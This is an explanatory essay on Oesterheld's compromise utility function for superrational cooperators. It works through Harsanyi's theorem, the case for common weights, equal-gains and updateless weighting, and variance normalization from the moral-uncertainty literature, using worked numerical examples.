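# Oesterheld's compromise utility function for superrational cooperators, and the dispute over its weights

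## Why cooperation without contact leads to a weighted sum of utilities

Superrationality, a term the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in 1983, is a form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or enforce promises. Each agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence that similar reasoners will choose likewise. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld applied the idea to agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another, and concluded that they should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. A utility function measures numerically how much an agent wants each outcome, and a weight is the positive number that multiplies one agent's function in the sum. Oesterheld's argument supports using a weighted sum much more strongly than it supports any particular choice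 of weights, which affects how much each agent gets from the compromise.

The donation game, Oesterheld's version of an experiment by Hofstadter, is the simplest case. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. An answer of C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, and an answer of D adds $5 to the player's own. Everyone cares only about their own money. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more from D than from C, so players who follow standard game theory all answer D and get $5 each. If they all answered C, each would get 19 × $2 = $38. If the players reason so much alike that they will almost certainly give the same answer, the realistic outcomes are all C and all D, and a player who answers C has reason to expect the better one. A much weaker correlation can also be enough. If each other player is 14 percentage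 points more likely to answer C when I answer C than when I answer D, the expected benefit of answering C is 0.14 × $38 = $5.32, which exceeds the $5 I give up.

Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes, reject this reasoning. Many of Hofstadter's friends also rejected it. Hofstadter (1985) admitted that their firm defense of defection disturbed him, and wondered whether the one-shot dilemma might be undecidable. The dispute over weights arises only for those who accept the reasoning.

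Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality usually fail on Earth, because people have better evidence about each other's behavior than their own choices provide. A sufficiently large universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do and about whom we have no such evidence. Some of them care about what happens outside their own region. Suppose an agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can add 1 to its own utility, or add 100 to the utility of distant agents who also value art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world full of art and misery faces the reverse choice. If each helps the other, both gain more than if each had served only its own values. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A cooperator is any agent who takes part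 and whose decision correlates with one's own. How far the correlation reaches is contested. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not, and trade is worthwhile only with the second group.

### From correlation to a compromise utility function

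In the donation game, "the others do what I do" has a clear meaning because everyone faces the same two options. It loses that meaning once the players differ, as in Oesterheld's example of a game with cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. They know each other's tastes, cannot talk, and must send their parcels of cake before any arrive. One redistribution that benefits everyone gives player 1 a strawberry cake and two vanilla cakes, player 2 a strawberry cake, and player 3 two vanilla cakes. If the players may cut the cakes, infinitely many other redistributions also benefit everyone. Similarity of reasoning alone therefore does not determine how much vanilla player 1 should expect back after sending player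 2 some strawberry.

In principle, an evidential decision theorist picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. This requires probabilities for everyone else's actions given each of one's own, and Oesterheld sees no practical way to assign them when the players are asymmetric. He therefore proposes that the agent choose a compromise utility function u\* for all cooperators to maximize in place of their own. The agent then works out the plan for everybody that maximizes the expected value of u\* and carries out its own part. "I adopt u\*, so they adopt u\*" is a far more natural correlation than "I send half a strawberry cake, so they send a third of a vanilla one", though Oesterheld grants that it need not hold.

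Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* similarly treats "decide by this procedure" as the action that agents share. In one of its examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Both expect to gain from following the procedure if it sets Bob's transfer anywhere between $2 and $2.50, so the procedure has to specify the amount.

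### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

Summing everyone's utilities, the obvious candidate for u\*, requires choosing a scale for each utility function, because preferences don't determine one. Oesterheld works with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which represent an agent's preferences between gambles by their expected values. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The constant b doesn't affect which option has the highest total, since it changes every total equally, but the factor a can. Suppose player 2's utility is 4s + v and player 3's is s + v, where s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake each receives. Maximizing the plain sum means giving a spare strawberry cake to player 2, while a spare vanilla cake could go to either. Multiplying player 2's function by 100 sends both cakes to player 2, and dividing it by 10 instead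 sends both to player 3, even though player 2's preferences haven't changed. Choosing the scale of a player's utility function therefore amounts to choosing that player's weight in the sum.

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied the result that narrows the field. Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, use it in the same form. Let P and Q be two gambles over outcomes. Suppose that whenever every cooperator ranks P at least as high as Q, u\* does so too. Then, up to scale and zero point,

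u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ, with no λ below zero.

The reasoning is short. If all cooperators are indifferent between two gambles, the condition applies in both directions, and u\* must rank them equal. So the expected value of u\* depends only on the list of the cooperators' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles mixes those expected utilities in the same proportions, and it does the same to the expected value of u\*, which forces the dependence to be linear. The condition also rules out negative weights, at least when the cooperators' functions are independent of one another. (Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, which later authors repaired.)

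A superrational agent has little reason to reject the condition. Oesterheld points out that by adopting it, the agent learns only that the others also won't give anything up to move from P to Q when everyone likes P at least as much as Q. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the condition still yield something close to a weighted sum.

The weights, however, remain undetermined. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) makes the same point about Harsanyi's original result and adds further axioms to determine them. Without such additions, an agent can satisfy the condition without cooperating at all, by setting its own weight to 1 and all others to 0.

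### Why everyone must use the same weights

Oesterheld argued that cooperators should not lean even a little toward their own values. Suppose two agents are in symmetrical positions, and each may face a choice between taking x for itself and giving x + ε to the other. If both always give, each ends up ε ahead. An agent that gives its own values more weight refuses when ε is small. If both agents give themselves double weight, for example, each keeps 10 rather than give 11, so each gets 10 when it could have had 11. Both could then gain by trading again, and would have reason to go on until their compromise functions converged. Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that every biased compromise wastes something in this way, but had no formal proof.

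Treutlein later supplied one under two assumptions. The first is additive separability, which means that an agent's total utility is the sum of what each agent's action contributes, whatever the others do. This is a natural assumption for agents who cannot affect one another, but it excludes some values, such as caring about average happiness across the universe, or wanting a theorem proved at least once somewhere, since a second proof would then add nothing. Oesterheld showed that if the assumption holds for all cooperators, it also holds for u\*, so each of them can maximize its own part of u\* without guessing what the others are doing. Treutlein's second assumption is that the frontier of what each agent can achieve alone is smooth, without kinks. Under these assumptions, cooperators who maximize weighted sums whose weights differ in their ratios, not just their overall size, never reach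 a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

In the proof, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities converts its own utility into another's until the rate at which it can do so equals the ratio of its weights. If two agents each give their own utility twice the weight of the other's, the first stops where one more unit for the second would cost it half a unit, and the second stops where giving up one more unit would yield two for the first. If both then go slightly further in these proportions, for every unit the second gives up it gets one back, while the first loses half a unit and receives two. This kind of surplus vanishes only when the rates agree, which happens only when both agents use the same weights.

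Conversely, if utilities are separable and all cooperators use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, even if the frontier isn't smooth. The cooperators' best actions together produce the highest possible weighted total, and any change that helped someone without hurting anyone would raise that total further, which is impossible. At a corner of the frontier, the weights may not need to match exactly, since different sets of weights can lead to the same corner, and Treutlein expects small differences to be harmless there. Sharing weights is also a weaker requirement than impartiality, because it prevents each agent from favoring itself but allows all of them to favor the same agent.

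Differing beliefs are a more serious problem for fixed weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would welcome a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out this bet. With roughly equal weights it always halves the cake, giving each 20, and Critch proves that any other fixed weights leave at least one of them expecting less than 27. A Pareto optimal policy has to calculate each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs, and shift weight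 over time toward whoever predicted the observations better. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum.

Economists know a more general version of the difficulty. When people's beliefs differ, a planner who maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous preference ends up following a single person. Nakamura (2025) recounts this result in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* and extends it to people with vaguer beliefs, finding that even a slight disagreement about which probabilities are most plausible forces the planner to ignore someone.

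One reply is to disregard "spurious" unanimity, in which people agree on an act only because their beliefs and their aims both differ. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) restricts the unanimity condition in this way and recovers a linear sum. This reply seems to suit a planner better than traders, because Alice and Bob each value the bet at 27 by their own beliefs and aims. Distant cooperators will surely have different evidence about the universe. Treutlein's fuller model lets them hold different beliefs once they know their own situation, but it derives those beliefs from a common prior, an assumption Treutlein leaves to future work to relax.

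### The 100-to-1 example

A small example of trade shows what remains undecided when agents share beliefs and have additively separable utilities. The example is illustrative rather than a published result, though Treutlein also studies resource-splitting with square-root returns. Two agents live in separate universes. The first has 100 units of some resource and the second has 1. Each agent cares about a different cause and can split its units between the two causes. A cause's value is the square root of what it receives in the first universe plus the square root of what it receives in the second. Without a compromise, each agent spends everything on its own cause, and the default outcome is (√100, √1) = (10, 1).

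Because of the square roots, the first units spent on a neglected cause do a lot of good. An agent that puts weights w₁ and w₂ on the two causes does best to split its units in the ratio w₁² to w₂². Here are three ways of acting:

| | First agent's cause | Second agent's cause |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10 | 1 |
| Each agent weights its own cause ten times as heavily as the other | 10.05 | 1.99 |
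| Both agents weight the first cause four times as heavily as the second | 10.67 | 2.67 |

Both agents do better under the biased compromise (middle row) than under the default, and better still under the common weights (last row). Under the common weights, each agent spends sixteen seventeenths of its units on the first cause. The second agent gives away almost all its units but still gains, because the first agent sends it nearly 6 units.

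With common weights the first agent contributes 10 × (w₁, w₂)/√(w₁² + w₂²) to the two causes, and the second contributes a tenth of that. The totals therefore always satisfy

u₁² + u₂² = 121,

a quarter circle of radius 11, and every point on it corresponds to some pair of common weights. The default lies well inside, since 10² + 1² = 101. Both agents gain on the stretch of the circle between (10, 4.58), where the second agent takes the whole benefit, and (10.95, 1), where the first does. In terms of weights, the first cause must count between about 2.2 and 11 times as much as the second. Outside that range the outcome is still Pareto optimal, but one of the agents would have done better to stay out. Inside it, each agent prefers the weights that the other likes least, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Treutlein's gives a reason to stop at one point rather than another.

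## Oesterheld's proposal: weights that give everyone the same gain

The simplest choice is to set every weight to 1. Harsanyi defended this choice for social welfare with an original position, in which people must choose before they know which of them they will be. Someone with an equal chance of becoming any of n people has an expected utility of (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, and maximizing this average is the same as maximizing the unweighted sum. Oesterheld thinks the argument has some extra appeal for superrational agents, who may have reason to decide as they would have before learning where they live and what they own. But the average makes sense only if everyone's utility is measured in the same units, so setting the weights to 1 still leaves open how to scale each person's utility.

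A common way to choose the scale is range normalization, which sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. It fails for an agent whose utility has no upper limit. In the 100-to-1 example, each cause could receive between 0 and √100 + √1 = 11, so range normalization gives the two causes equal weight. Both agents then split their units evenly, and each cause ends up with about 7.78. The second agent gains, because it had 1, but the first agent had 10 and would do better to stay out. Oesterheld makes the same point with a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. Under equal weights, the millionaire gives half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little back.

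Equal resources don't solve the problem. Oesterheld imagines one agent that cares almost only about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable. Another agent divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. Suppose an ordinary decision could either raise the first agent's normalized utility by 0.01 or make a good state 10 percentage points more likely. The range-normalized sum favors the second agent ten to one in this and every similar decision. The first agent gets its way only when its rare goal comes within reach, which may never happen.

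This matters more for superrational cooperators than for a government, because nobody can make them take part. An agent who adopts range normalization because it stands to do well learns very little about what agents who stand to do badly will choose. It could hope they will compromise on other terms that still help it. But Oesterheld warns that looking for ways to exploit or exclude others is evidence that others are doing the same.

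### Starting from the gains

Oesterheld therefore begins with the result that a neutral compromise should have, and works back to the weights. His criterion, which he labels Assumption B, is that the expected gain from adopting the compromise utility function u\* is the same for each cooperator. In its simplest version, cooperator i's gain is

E[uᵢ | u\*] − E[uᵢ | no compromise],

which is what i expects if the cooperators adopt u\*, minus what i expects if they don't compromise at all.

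In the 100-to-1 example, the agents start at (10, 1) and common weights take them to some point on the circle u₁² + u₂² = 121. If both gain the same amount g, then (10 + g)² + (1 + g)² = 121, so g is about 0.84 and the outcome is (10.84, 1.84). To reach this outcome, the first cause's weight must be about 5.9 times the second's.

Oesterheld calls the criterion "underspecified" and leaves several choices open, including the default outcome from which gains are measured. In the donation game, each player gets $33 more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. But if a player's cooperating makes each other player only 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate, it raises that player's own expected payoff by 32 cents. Either figure could count as the gain. Oesterheld suggests that an agent might use its decision theory to decide between them, comparing what it expects if it cooperates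 with what it expects if it defects, though he admits that these expectations are hard to calculate.

He also considers measuring an agent's gain from its own participation by comparing the full compromise with one that omits that agent and its term in the sum. For two agents this makes no difference, since removing either one leaves no compromise. In a large group, though, an agent whose values overlap with other people's would get much of the benefit without joining. Oesterheld likens this measure to voting power, a member's ability to change a group's decisions. Treutlein likewise leaves the right default open, since agents who never negotiate have no talks that could break down.

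Another open question is whether gains should be equal or proportional to what each value system puts in. If an agent knows that another cooperator already shares its utility function, joining may bring it nothing extra. To preserve the incentive to join, Oesterheld suggests dividing each gain by a measure of the resources invested. He mentions the Shapley value as a possible inspiration; it credits each member of a group with its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. If gains in the 100-to-1 example had to be proportional to the agents' units instead of equal, the first agent's gain would be a hundred times the second's. The outcome would be about (10.95, 1.01), with the second agent getting almost nothing from the trade.

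Equal gains still depend on the scale of each agent's utility function, because "the same gain" compares one agent's utility with another's. Equal weights were suspect for the same reason. If we measure the second agent's utility in units half as large, all its numbers double, and equal gains lead to about (10.90, 1.45) in the original units instead of (10.84, 1.84). Oesterheld accepts this dependence but argues that it does less harm here than in a plain sum. A badly chosen scale can make a plain sum disastrous for someone, whereas equal gains still leave everyone better off, though unevenly.

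The defense is sound but limited, because equal gains can pick any point on the stretch of the circle where both agents benefit, depending on the units chosen. Until something fixes the scale, the criterion rules out only the outcomes that leave someone no better off, and the agents' disagreement was about the others. Treutlein goes further, concluding that splitting gains equally makes sense only when the parties have a common currency, such as money, that is worth the same to each of them. Distant agents with arbitrary values have no such currency.

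Oesterheld's criterion for the weights is equal gains. He mentions variance normalization, which scales every utility function to have the same variance, only as "an example of a promising line of research" toward finding suitable weights, mainly because of a result linking it to equal voting power. He did not show that it produces equal gains. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts Oesterheld's paper, treats "variance-voting" and "equal gains from trade" as names for the same compromise function. But the post's more detailed procedure uses them separately, adjusting the weights until everyone receives roughly equal benefits *measured in* variance-normalized units. On that reading, variance normalization supplies the scale that the equal-gains criterion lacks, and the criterion then determines the weights.

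### Cakes that no weights can share out

Even with the scale settled, there may be no weights that give everyone the same gain. This happens in the game with the three cake owners, which Oesterheld calls superrational cake cutting. We can write the players' utilities from s strawberry and v vanilla cakes as s + 2v, 4s + v and s + v. Their starting utilities are then 3, 3 and 1, and redistributing their six cakes can raise all three, to 5, 4 and 2.

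Maximizing a weighted sum won't reliably give every player the same gain. Because the utilities are linear, a player's tenth slice of strawberry is worth as much as the first, so all the strawberry goes to whichever player has the highest weighted value for it. The same is true of vanilla. Two flavors can go to at most two players, so somebody gets no cake.

The exception is when several divisions tie for the highest sum. With weights of 2, 1 and 4 for players 1, 2 and 3, a strawberry cake adds 4 to the sum whether player 2 or player 3 eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 4 whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. Some of the tied divisions are excellent, and one gives each player a gain of about 1.57. But giving all six cakes to player 3 produces the same sum. The players cannot confer, and the compromise function does not determine which of the tied divisions to choose.

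Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when expected utilities vary continuously with the weights. In the cake-cutting example they don't. If player 3's weight rises from 3.9 to 4.1 while the others stay at 2 and 1, player 3 goes from getting no cake to getting all of it. In the 100-to-1 example, diminishing returns mean that a small change in the weights shifts only a few units from one cause to the other, so the agents can adjust the weights until their gains match. Treutlein proves that if utilities are additively separable and the set of achievable outcomes is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches, each Pareto optimal outcome requires one particular contribution from every agent. Treutlein also thinks that exact ties are very unlikely in practice, since two agents' frontiers would need straight stretches with the same slope. Cake cutting is therefore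 more an awkward special case than a general refutation, although small errors in the weights could still greatly change the share of an agent with nearly linear values.

### Before or after the flavor is known

Gains also depend on what the agents know when they calculate them. Oesterheld illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake maker. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one they have no cake, but they know that on day two each will receive two buttons for the machine, which makes only one flavor. Each agent may press only one button: the first sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. They can agree on a compromise on day one, before they know the flavor.

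On day one their positions are symmetrical, so adding u₁ = 2s₁ + v₁ and u₂ = s₂ + 2v₂ with equal weights seems fair. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. If they stick to the sum, agent 2 gets all the cake. Oesterheld suggests that 2u₁ + u₂ might now look more natural, since it values a vanilla cake equally in either agent's hands, and each agent would then send the larger amount to the other. Taking the smaller amount as one cake, and supposing that the two flavors were equally likely, the policies compare as follows:

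| | Agent 1's utility if vanilla | Agent 2's utility if vanilla | Each agent's expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Weights fixed on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If the machine makes strawberry, the agents' results swap. Both agents would therefore want to commit to the original weights on day one, even though one of them is certain to regret it.

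Oesterheld concludes that the weights should be updateless. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Agent 1 sends its vanilla cake to agent 2 for the same reason.

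Welfare economists distinguish preferences *ex ante*, before uncertainty resolves, from preferences *ex post*, after it resolves (Mongin and Pivato 2018). Updateless weights are based on *ex ante* preferences. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson 1981) proves that any rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome and satisfies a linearity condition maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. The linearity condition means that everyone's expected utility is the same whether the group applies the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves. Recalculating the weights to equalize gains in each new situation loses this property, and in the cake maker example it lowers each agent's expected utility by 0.4.

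On day two, agent 1 could object that it is about to give away everything it could have had, and that the strawberry machine that would have repaid it doesn't exist. It agreed to cooperate because it expected to gain more that way than by going alone, which is no longer true. An updateless agent would answer that agent 1 simply lost a good bet. But agent 1 made that bet only if, while the flavor was still unknown, it committed itself or was the kind of agent that needs no commitment.

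Real cooperators may never have had a day one, because according to CLR's post, even people who have thought little about the subject will have some idea of whether updateless weights would favor their values. Someone who commits because they expect to gain can't infer that those who expect to lose will commit too. Oesterheld makes the same argument against range normalization, and it applies equally here. CLR also doubts that people could go through with such a compromise once they found themselves on the losing side. It accepts only a conditional commitment to act as though one had committed earlier, if further thought shows that committing earlier would have been rational.

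If the losers leave, others can stop cooperating too. Oesterheld describes a "donation ladder", a long line of people who can each give the next person $5 or keep $2. While nobody knows their place in line, everyone has reason to give, because the person before them probably reasons the same way. Once people know their places, the first person has nobody to receive from and keeps the $2. The second person can foresee this and does the same, and so on down the line. Updateless participants would all still give after learning their places.

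Oesterheld doubts that the problem will often arise. A loss in this universe might be made up in another, so to know that a compromise is a bad deal, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of what decisions its cooperators face across the multiverse and how those decisions affect different values. He adds that information that would greatly shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that it would be important to persuade superrationalists to become updateless before they come across it. His argument is reassuring about local bad luck but less so about the kind of knowledge CLR has in mind, because an agent with unusual, hard-to-satisfy values can suspect that others will find it difficult to help it without surveying the multiverse.

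### Compromise without a formula

Oesterheld is frank about how much of this is informal. Many of his arguments assume that the agents' decisions correlate perfectly, and he hopes that the results generalize. His own calculation for a simple two-player trade shows why they might not. Suppose an agent can either gain b for itself or give B to the other. With perfect correlation it should give whenever B is larger than b. Otherwise it should give only if

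B > b / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

where P(C | C) and P(C | D) are the probabilities that the other agent cooperates if this one cooperates or defects. If each agent has an 80% chance of matching the other's choice, B must exceed b / (0.8 − 0.2), or five thirds of b. In effect, the agent values the other's utility at 60% of its own, which is a bias of the kind that common weights were meant to remove. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate less with those whose values differ from theirs, trades between them will face the highest thresholds.

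Oesterheld thinks people can cooperate without a formal solution, and that having one wouldn't be enough. People manage most negotiations with an ordinary sense of fairness. And since we can't write down our own utility functions, let alone those of distant strangers, any compromise we reach will be as vague as our description of the values that go into it. He offers some rules of thumb instead. If a resource is only mildly useful to cooperators but very valuable to another prominent value system, they should make sure it goes there. They should favor the value systems with the most at stake in the decision at hand. Where cooperators are evenly divided on an issue, neither side should spend anything on it. (Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control could cancel out part of their budgets and give the money to a cause both support.)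 Cooperators should also ask whether superrationalists with different values would plausibly have reached the same decision.

Another of these rules applies to cases like the agent with the rare goal. Values that can seldom be advanced should perhaps get disproportionate attention when an opportunity comes up, because otherwise those who hold them would have little reason to join the compromise. CLR also warns against settling for just any action that the compromise function rates as good. The easiest good deeds tend to serve the most widely shared values, so if everyone stops at those deeds, value systems that are hard to help will predictably lose out, even though the weights were chosen to give them an equal gain.

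## Variance normalization and the idea of an equal say

Philosophers devised variance normalization for a different problem, deciding what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is right. A popular answer is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness under a theory is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. You multiply this figure by your credence in the theory (how likely you think it is to be true) and add up the results for all the theories. As with people's utilities, the sum makes sense only if the figures share a unit, and moral theories have no built-in common unit.

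Average utilitarianism aims at the highest average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism at the highest sum. If we assume the two assign the same values to worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are vastly higher under total utilitarianism, so even someone nearly certain of average utilitarianism should almost always do what total utilitarianism recommends. If we instead assume they assign the same values to worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism nearly always prevails.

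Cases where two theories agree don't always provide a common unit for comparing them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. Both theories imply that saving two identical people is twice as good as saving one, but if saving one person is the unit, the exchange rate between the theories depends on who is saved. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, it is 9 and about 0.54. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, describe the same difficulty for an agent that is unsure about preferences rather than moral theories.

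### Spread as a common unit

Cotton-Barratt worked out the main results in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), after conversations about moral uncertainty, and MacAskill took them up in a doctoral thesis the following year. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the fullest statement in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), where they propose using the spread of a theory's ratings as the common unit.

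Here is a small case, adapted from *Moral Uncertainty*, in which you have equal credence in two theories:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, doubled | Theory 1 plus doubled theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 5 | 10 | 28 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 11 | 22 | 22 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Theory 1 has a mean of 10 and a variance of (64 + 36 + 16 + 100)/4 = 54. Theory 2 has a variance of 13.5. Doubling a set of numbers quadruples its variance, so doubling theory 2's ratings makes the variances equal, and A then has the highest total. Multiplying theory 2's ratings by ten instead would represent the theory just as well, but D would then win by 110 to 68.

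Many other rules would fix the scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories. Andrew Sepielli replied that one might as well equalize the distance from the mean to the best option. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar point about utilities, using the distance from the worst option to the mean. Both meant to show that the choice of rule was arbitrary. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that we can judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which you have equal credence should have equal influence over your decisions.

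Sepielli's and Sen's alternatives fail this test because they give different weights to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one theory assigns 0 to 99 options and −100 to one, and another assigns 0 to 99 options and +100 to one. The best option is 1 above the mean under the first theory and 99 above it under the second. Equalizing those distances makes the first theory count 99 times as much as the second.

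The paper's argument against range normalization uses the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, lying is as bad according to the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is according to the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory, like Oesterheld's agent with the rare goal, seldom has much of its range at stake.

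Variance normalization reduces this imbalance. Suppose one theory rates half of 100 options 1 and the other half 0, while another rates one option 1, one −1 and the rest 0. The first theory's range is 2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance) and the second's is about 14, so equalizing the variances gives the second theory about seven times the range of the first.

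It is less clear whether this is enough for Sophie. In a theory with only two levels, the gap between them is at least 2 standard deviations, so with four relatives to save, Sophie should lie only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. That standard deviation would exceed 300 lives if even one option in a quadrillion reached the ten-billion limit. Variance normalization therefore gives the intuitive answer only if catastrophes on that scale make up a tiny share of the options.

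### Two ways to define an equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord formally define "equal say" in two ways and ask which normalization each definition supports. Their argument rests on these definitions rather than on such cases.

A theory that rates every option the same never affects a decision, so the first definition gives a theory more say the further its ratings are from uniform. If we treat ratings as coordinates, a theory that rates two options 4 and 1 is the point (4, 1). Uniform ratings lie on the diagonal, and the nearest point there is (2.5, 2.5), where both ratings equal the theory's mean. For any given number of options, the distance to the nearest uniform point is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variance.

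Other measures of distance equalize different quantities. Adding up the differences along each coordinate equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, and counting only the largest difference equalizes the range. The authors note that only straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but they accept that preferring it may be a matter of mathematical taste. This definition therefore doesn't rule out range normalization, which they had already rejected because of Sophie.

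The second definition borrows the idea of voting power, the probability that one vote decides an election if all patterns of other votes are equally likely. The authors ask what a theory gains from its first tiny amount of credence. Suppose the combined ratings of the other theories favor B over A, and the new theory favors A. The extra credence reverses the decision only if the combined ratings of A and B were already very close. The gap can be wider if the new theory rates A and B further apart, so the chance of a reversal is proportional to the difference between the new theory's ratings.

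The authors measure a theory's say by the chance that it reverses a decision, multiplied by the improvement the reversal brings. They include the improvement because, under utilitarianism, getting the right decision about a pinprick matters much less than getting the right one about a million deaths. If only the chance counted, theories would need the same mean absolute difference between pairs of options. The chance and the improvement are each proportional to the difference between the two options, so their product is proportional to the squared difference, which averages twice the variance for two randomly chosen options. The authors require the improvement to be measured in the units used to make the decision, and prove that only variance normalization then gives every theory an equal say.

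The proof assumes almost complete ignorance of what the other theories favor. Before the new credence arrives, swapping the options' labels must make no difference to the probabilities of their combined ratings, and no pattern of ratings may be ruled out. A further condition concerns the decisions themselves: the presence of one option must reveal nothing about which others are available. (Two technical conditions keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite.)

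Cooperators may know much more than this. In the 100-to-1 example, each agent knows exactly what the other wants. If cooperators know that most of them want less suffering, a decision between reducing suffering and creating art will rarely be close, so a little extra weight on art will rarely change it. Two agents with equal variance could then have very unequal voting power.

Variance is the only normalization that both definitions can support, and the authors conclude that it is the best of its kind. The voting argument seems the stronger of the two, since there is a clear reason to count the size of an improvement as well as its probability. The link to voting power is also what drew Oesterheld to the method.

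### Which decisions, and which options

To apply the method, we must decide which options the variance covers. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that normalizing separately within each decision leads to cycles. Suppose you have 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. When a decision has only two options, any such normalization reduces each theory to a vote weighted by your credence in it. B then beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%.

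Normalizing within each decision also prevents a decision from mattering more under one theory than another. Whether to lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. The authors therefore equalize the theories' expected variance across all the decisions a person might face. This makes the method harder to use, because you need to know roughly where an option stands among all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not offering a practical procedure.

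In *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer the narrower version, partly because people can use it. They add that if theories really are incomparable, no decision has higher stakes for one theory than for another, so the method can't misrepresent the relative stakes. The broader version seems to suit cooperators better, because Oesterheld wanted agents to fix their weights before learning what decisions they would face, and the narrower version recalculates the weights for each decision.

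The variance also depends on how we count options. Suppose option D in the table is really two options with the same ratings, such as turning a switch left or right. The variance then rises from 54 to 59.2 for theory 1 and to 66.2 for the doubled theory 2. Equalizing them again lowers theory 2's weight by about 5%, although nothing of moral importance has changed. A probability measure fixes this by assigning each option a share of the whole space of options. If D has a quarter of the space, its two versions have an eighth each, and both variances stay at 54. A measure also allows many theories without a best or worst option to have a finite variance, if extreme values are rare enough.

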